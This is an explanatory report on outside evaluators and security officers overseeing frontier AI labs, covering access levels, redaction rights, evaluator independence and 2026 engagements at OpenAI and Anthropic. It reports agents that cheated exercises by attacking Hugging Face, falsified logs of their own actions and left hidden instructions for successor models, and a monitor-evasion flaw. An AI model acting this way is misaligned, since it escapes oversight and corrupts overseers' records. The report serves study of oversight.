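# External Ethics Observers and Security Officers in High-Sensitivity AI Research

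## What outside observers and security officers do

External ethics observers and security officers oversee AI research that an organisation cannot carry out in the open. An external observer is an outside person or body that the organisation allows to judge the work and report on it. The term covers ethics advisers, ethics panels and the technical evaluators who test AI models. These evaluators include embedded evaluators, who since 2026 have worked inside some AI companies with access to non-public models, records or staff. A security officer protects sensitive material and controls access to it. An officer who protects information rather than equipment or a site may be called a confidentiality officer. In an AI company, several people may share the job, including security engineers and lawyers.

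Outside observers and security officers oversee high-sensitivity research, meaning research whose materials or results could cause harm or breach a legal duty if they reached the wrong people. In AI, these materials include model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records from tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, could themselves help an attacker. The law restricts who may see personal data and classified material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, adds that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company can choose to show an outsider its own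 trade secrets, but it cannot waive a privacy statute or a secrecy classification.

### Why the two roles conflict

An observer needs access to the research and freedom to report on it, and the security officer restricts both. Their roles conflict even when both act in good faith, because the access that makes an observer useful also makes a leak more damaging. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, argues that, leaving resources aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

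Companies and evaluators tend to start from opposite defaults about access to information. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, holds that outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and should show that they can keep it safe before they receive any. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) would give evaluators whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. The disagreement is over whether evaluators must justify access or companies must justify refusing it. The Forum's rule suits a narrow job, such as re-running a test that the company has already run. It suits an open-ended inquiry badly, because an observer can hardly show that a document is necessary without knowing that it exists.

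Security officers worry about what an observer writes down as well as what the observer sees. Employees may tell a visitor things they have never raised with management. Courts can also compel disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company lawyer therefore has reason to want fewer written records, even when the company has nothing discreditable to hide.

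Outside observers and security officers depend on each other. Nobody will open secret work to an outsider without safeguards, and in other fields safeguards are what make outside access possible. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away. But even when a security officer does the job perfectly, the public has only the company's word that the hidden work is sound, and that word becomes more credible only when someone independent has examined the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records broad academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can make such access possible. It also records a gap between the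 secure facilities that are possible and those that exist.

### A request for transcripts

In a hypothetical example of the conflict, a team at an AI company tests whether a model about to be released could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. The team asks the model 200 laboratory questions, and biologists grade the answers. The score is well below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards. An external observer reads the two-page summary and asks for the full transcripts.

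The request to see the transcripts is reasonable because the summary doesn't show why the model scored badly. The model may not know the answers, it may know them but refuse to give them, or the team may have asked in the wrong way. If the model is refusing, anyone who gets around the refusals can get the answers too. The transcripts might show which explanation is right, but they are also the most hazardous documents in the building, because some of the answers may be correct and the biologists' marks show which ones.

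*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off and suggests three ways to ease it: redact sensitive details that are not core to the results, restrict the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements. Redaction works poorly here because the hazardous detail is the evidence. If the laboratory steps are blacked out, the observer can see that the model answered but cannot judge whether the answer would have worked. A non-disclosure agreement discourages the observer from discussing the material but does not protect it if a laptop is stolen. The security officer therefore restricts access. One member of the observer's team, a biologist whom the company has vetted, reads the transcripts in a locked room on a company machine, and the officer screens her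 notes before they leave.

Suppose the observer's notes contain the sentence "the team marked 70 refusals as wrong answers". This would not help a terrorist, but it is embarrassing, and the officer works for the company. If the officer strikes it out, the security measure becomes a way to hide bad news.

A redaction right lets an organisation remove confidential material from an observer's report before publication, while editorial control is the power to decide the report's conclusions and whether to publish it. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a narrow redaction right and the evaluator editorial control. They also recommend that the evaluator tell readers whether the redactions are material to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, and they want auditors to draw adverse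 inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do. For the biology test, that would mean publishing a statement that the observer could not confirm the score, a modest sanction that removes some of the advantage of refusing access.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Job titles reveal little about how such an arrangement works. A company's "independent adviser" may be someone it can dismiss by email. Five questions get further:

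1. Who appoints, pays and removes the person? Independence means freedom from the overseen organisation in appointment, payment, removal and publication. These are four separate matters, and an observer can easily have one without the rest: a foundation may pay the fee while the company keeps the power to end the visit.
2. What may they see? The answer belongs in the mandate, the written statement of what a role may see, whom it may tell and what it may decide. Without one, the observer has to negotiate each request afresh, usually with someone who would rather say no.
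3. Whom may they tell? The public is one possible audience. Another is somebody with more authority than the people under review, such as a board committee or a regulator, and taking a disagreement there is called escalation. Sometimes an observer may publish a fact heard from staff only after the company has issued an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.
4. Can they stop the work? A security officer can often stop a document from leaving the building. That is a power over the observer, and it does not follow that anybody in the arrangement can stop an experiment.
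5. What happened? Good terms on paper may never have faced a test, and a weak mandate in the hands of a stubborn person may still have changed something.

### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds a model. The table below follows their scheme and adds a last row for the access embedded evaluators have to live systems and staff.

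| Access | What the observer gets | What it can reveal | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries to the model and its outputs | Abilities and failures that ordinary testing brings out | Backdoors and rare failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates of ability | Problems that need full access to the internals |
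| White-box | Weights, internal activity, freedom to retrain the model | Dormant abilities and the mechanisms behind bad behaviour | Faults in how the company trained and tested the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Flawed tests, bad data, weak reasoning about risk | Practice that departs from the documents |
| Live systems and staff | Monitoring tools, internal models, interviews, meetings | Safeguards that fail in daily use | Skilled, deliberate concealment |

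Even the lowest level of access varies. An observer with black-box access to the finished product would meet the same refusals as any customer. If the company also supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the observer in the biology example can find out whether the model knows the answers without reading the team's transcripts. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected material, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The security officer's concerns grow as access deepens. A skilled outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone.

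The kinds of access in these rows cannot be ranked from least to most. Someone with all the weights still cannot tell how the company chose its test questions, and someone with all the documents may miss a backdoor in the model. Auditors can also have white-box access without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, writing about dangerous-capability tests, said that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

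Time limits what an observer can do. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less.

The main argument for giving outside observers internal access is that they can find faults that tests of a model would not reveal. In March 2026, one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it could evade the monitors. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

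Deception is harder to detect than error. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks, take the company's statements largely at face value, and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, they spend months, review internal records and interview staff, which can expose negligence and cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud. The third level, a multiyear engagement with white-box access and authority to examine anything, should catch most concealment. Only the fourth is meant to withstand a company determined to cheat, and in January 2026 they judged it infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and reach several million dollars a year for the top two.

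Engineering may resolve part of the conflict. Observers also have secrets to protect: if a company sees an evaluator's test questions, the questions can end up in training data, and the next model will score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), half of whose authors work at Google, describes a way for both sides to keep their secrets. Each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and then uploads its material. Code runs only when both sides approve it, and the enclave outputs aggregate scores and shuts down. A 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five rows of data. The new pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter commercial models, against private test questions from the benchmark consortium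 MLCommons.

The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to collude with it. Aggregate scores are also of little use to a biologist who needs to read the answers or to anyone who wants to interview staff, so these people still need the locked room.

### From a finding to an improved outcome

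An observer can have plenty of access without changing anything. Crediting an observer with an improved outcome requires showing that the observer found a problem, the finding reached someone with authority, that person had the problem fixed, somebody checked the fix, and the organisation would not have found the problem otherwise.

In the biology example, the observer's colleague discovers the 70 refusals. She reports them to the executive in charge of safety rather than to the test team, which has a release date to meet. The executive orders a new round of tests on the helpful-only version, the score passes the company's threshold, and engineers add filters that block such questions. The observer then tests the filters by attacking them. Four of the five steps are now in place. The last is harder to establish, because another colleague might have noticed the scoring error the next morning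 anyway.

Real cases seldom show all five. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety issues, which developers then addressed before release. This account establishes a finding, a recipient with authority and a fix, but it doesn't establish whether anyone tested the fix or would have found the issues anyway. METR's discovery at Anthropic is better evidence on the last point because it required so much inside knowledge, but Anthropic's own engineers have that knowledge and might have made the same discovery later.

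A short visit does not leave enough time to check a fix. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues, in the embedded-assessment paper, favour a continuous presence, which lets evaluators follow a repair until it is finished and see whether it still works after the next change to the system. They concede that working close to a company for a long time may weaken an evaluator's independence, and suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the findings.

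Counting findings can mislead. Where reviews are voluntary, a company may invite observers mainly when it expects a clean report, so a short list of problems proves little. The prospect of an outside review may also push a company to take precautions earlier, and a count of findings would miss that benefit. Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations with and without an observer, or the same organisation before and after one arrived.

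## METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI, summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, work in its offices on two jobs. The first was to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The second was to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Both jobs gave METR far more access than it had in its early dealings with AI companies.

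### METR's earlier work

METR started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Some people called it an auditor after its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but METR described the tests as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said they did not provide meaningful oversight. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it never had the version that OpenAI later released.

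By 2025 METR had more information to review. Anthropic had drafted a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated that risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed that summer. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, an internal critique of it and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. To check the company's honesty, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It was able to interview only one before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

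METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange in which an outside reviewer's question made a difference. Anthropic first answered on a checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to keep its written reasoning clean may also learn to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Correcting a report is a smaller change than repairing a safeguard, but without METR's question Anthropic might well have published the wrong answer.

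Anthropic could check METR's text before publication but changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that the check was for leaks and not for unwelcome conclusions. It also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and conceded that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game its review.

In its next review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident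 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is not available when a developer is first deciding whether to release a model.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It intended to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them had set up or joined an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat.

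Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. In METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as contracting with METR for the inquiry, so Redwood's name on it is weaker evidence of an independent second opinion than it seems.

On 29 July the team and OpenAI agreed on a narrow mandate of seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had encouraged their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs. As a result, the team could not tell the public whether OpenAI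 had dealt with the problem.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. When the team arrived, about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and about 150,000 message board entries were available. The team asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, although the board entries came late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

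OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood Research team back for 5 and 6 August. This time the team tested how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. The team therefore warned in its second draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and provided nearly 1,200 more transcripts, picked by a simple search. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

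The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples it found were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out subtler ones. In a two-day inquiry, the team would have missed this and treated the transcripts as accurate.

On 3 August, the researchers proposed broader data collection to OpenAI, which chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time. OpenAI supplied the larger set after the researchers described how much might be missing in a draft meant for publication. Their right to publish their doubts may have prompted this, but OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and it may have just finished gathering the transcripts by then.

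The team had all the records, but three people could not read them in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The team handed most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what it could by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

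A more awkward problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team used to read the transcripts, was also one of the two models in the attack. It made up about 5% of the agents. The rest were a research model that OpenAI had since made unavailable even to its own researchers, so the team could not question it. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. They also say the job would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why they did not have more time or a model from another company.

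OpenAI paid the team no fee but gave it free use of its models, and the researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 of credit. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed nothing to contradict this.

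Under the agreement, the team could always describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them into the public version, and the team paraphrased others. The researchers state at the top of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of statement.

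OpenAI's influence on the report went beyond redaction, as it also commented on drafts. In response, the team corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they felt pressure. METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their substantive claims. Contract terms would not have removed the pressure, because it came from wanting to be invited again.

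The inquiry's findings reached OpenAI, whose own report drew partly on them, but making a repair and checking that it worked were outside the inquiry's mandate. It is unclear what OpenAI would have missed on its own, since its staff were studying the same records and nine of them spoke to the team at some length. The stronger case for the inquiry is its value to people outside OpenAI. The team published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, without having seen OpenAI's report in advance, so outsiders had a second account to compare with the company's. At the end of September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the United States Senate, which can demand changes that METR cannot.

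### The monitoring review

The other engagement ran from 21 July to 11 August, so the two overlapped. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and that both had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some technical staff. The researchers examined a safeguard that was in use, something the Hugging Face agreement had ruled out.

OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. AI companies fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, and evaluators can also lose information accidentally. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the devices on site is a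 simple precaution against both risks, and it need not limit what researchers can find.

The review found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

There is a good argument for publishing so little, since the details could help attackers, which now include AI agents. During the July incident, agents read the published ExploitGym paper and planned their cheating around what they inferred from it about the scoring.

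That argument does not justify the other restriction. OpenAI could redact the summary, and according to CNA the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. In this pilot, that gave OpenAI something closer to editorial control over the public version, whatever the full report said. Readers of the Hugging Face report know whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions, but readers of the monitoring summary do not. The sentence "OpenAI removed nothing that changes our conclusions" would have told them without helping an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

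This review came closer to improving the outcome than the inquiry did, though. The reviewers reported the problems they found to OpenAI, which could fix them. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and it said publicly that the findings had helped to strengthen the system. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and because OpenAI's claim covered only production safeguards, weaknesses elsewhere may have remained unpatched.

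It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have found the same problems alone. METR calls the vulnerabilities novel, which counts in the reviewers' favour. But the reviewers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some of the repairs may have been coming anyway. A return visit of a few days, with the 61 pages as a checklist, would have settled whether the patches worked and required little from OpenAI.

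### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and named METR as an example. METR's connections then came under scrutiny.

In a disclosure quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These ties are partly unavoidable, since few people know how to test AI systems and the companies employ many of them, but METR may share the companies'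 assumptions about which dangers deserve attention as a result.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the complaint to evaluators as a group. He points to overlap among their boards and to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into reducing risks from AI. One of his examples is a METR board member and former chief operating officer who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. If evaluators share people and donors, a second evaluator's opinion is less independent than a company might claim.

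The most widely read accusation, which concerns Anthropic's investors, is also the least well supported. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, which drew nearly 5 million views. Bass claims that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. If so, some of METR's backers would gain as Anthropic's value rose. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Moskovitz's reply rebuts the idea that he profits personally, but it does not fully remove the conflict, because a foundation has more to give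 away when its shares rise in value.

A commenter quoted by Protos also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was also one of four main authors on the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025. None of this shows that anyone influenced a review, but an audit firm would have to disclose ties like these and might have to turn down the work.

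METR bases its reply on its funding and disclosure policies. It depends mainly on donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. According to Infobae, it refuses funding from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free access and tokens. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. This is a reasonable answer on payment, and a better one than a commercial auditor could give, since the audited company usually pays the auditor.

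Donations do less to solve METR's dependence on developers for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does not count evaluators as independent if they hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and it needed OpenAI's data, model and goodwill to complete the Hugging Face inquiry. Gyges makes the related point that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A legal right of entry would change this, but more donations would not.

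METR's published record does not settle whether it has been captured by the companies it reviews. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both sabotage reviews, but an honest reviewer would also have agreed if Anthropic was right. METR published its disagreements too, including three in the 2025 review that it rated significant. A better test will come when METR rejects a company's central claim and the company has to decide whether to invite it back. OpenAI chose METR again in November as one of four outside assessors, though Mother Jones reported that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed.

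## Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic: the terms of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has slowed down, so he also wanted every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. During model training, they would also help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. According to Reuters, he also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

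Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the offer of employee-like access. Within days OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. A bank cannot send its supervisors away and has little say over what they read, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. They spent much of the next two months doing so.

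### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Six days after the essay appeared, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will assess alignment, test safeguards and "red-team" models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Faculty's staff are to have access "comparable to an employee's" and should be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

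Access was promised before the rules for it were set. Anthropic said that many details were still unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It cited the urgency of the work as its reason for paying now, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the idea to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither kind of fund exists yet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators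 across the field need a viable business model and that nobody has settled who will fund one.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. By September, according to Stanciuc, Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt the models that Faculty is supposed to judge, so a report that Claude was unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that would rule out evaluators with significant other business with the companies they assess.

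Accenture is at least not tied to one AI company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. That makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over a competitor, but it still has an interest in persuading businesses that AI models in general are safe to buy.

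The best argument for Accenture is its size. Two days before the announcement, Gyges had complained that METR did not have enough staff to check Anthropic, and a large consultancy can hire people faster than a nonprofit. Anthropic itself argued that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. This knowledge should help Faculty test safeguards on commercial products, but it seems less relevant to finding out whether a half-trained model is deceiving its developers.

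The agreement allows evaluators other than Faculty, and Anthropic said it would announce more "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also talking to METR about taking part at METR's own expense. That would remove the payment problem, though METR would still need Anthropic's permission to be there.

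### The October talks over publication

On 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both companies had said that evaluators should be free of editorial control. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors. One of the two people said the talks also covered having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

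Escorting visitors is ordinary security, and OpenAI staff had accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers during the summer's monitoring review. An escort does little harm while an evaluator is reading code, but can make interviews less candid, because an engineer who would admit in private to skipping a test may not admit it in front of a colleague.

The effect of the ban on working at two companies would depend on whether it covered individuals or organisations. There is a good case for stopping one person from reading OpenAI's training code and then Anthropic's. But if the ban covered whole organisations, a company could keep an evaluator away from its rivals simply by embedding it. Evaluators are already scarce, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Anthropic's agreement leaves Accenture free to work for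 other developers, so any ban there would presumably apply to individuals.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

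A new firm may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment would let Anthropic correct such mistakes. A right to approve the report goes much further and is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said about publishing without editorial control. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block a report by an evaluator it pays.

OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even under this narrower claim, what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk, as another of Reuters' sources noted. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training is a trade secret, but if the model has learned to cheat, the rewards may also explain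 why. A company could redact that passage in good faith and still leave the public unable to assess the finding.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

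OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and that the first assessments would focus on models in training and in internal use. Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research had argued in September that this was too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

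Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers. OpenAI has already seen something like it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will examine four claims:

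- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- demanding tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI;
- if a model did plan it, its reasoning would give it away.

Checking the first claim requires training records. A model may resist shutdown less in a test because it has become safer or because its developer trained it to do well on such tests, and its answers look the same either way. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, made this argument for deep access. Apollo will get relevant training code and data, as well as the rewards and available written reasoning from training runs. It will also be able to question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

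The agreement covers only certain models, periods and claims. OpenAI may withhold information if supplying it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have trouble checking that promise because it cannot see the withheld information, but it may tell the public about the limits on its work.

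METR will instead look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model's successful attempts), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run. Within those bounds, METR sets its own priorities and follows up what it finds, which is an improvement on the fixed list of seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry.

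In October, METR proposed that outside experts should ideally have code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including access to the code used for training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would be an obvious opportunity to check the repairs OpenAI says it made after the summer review.

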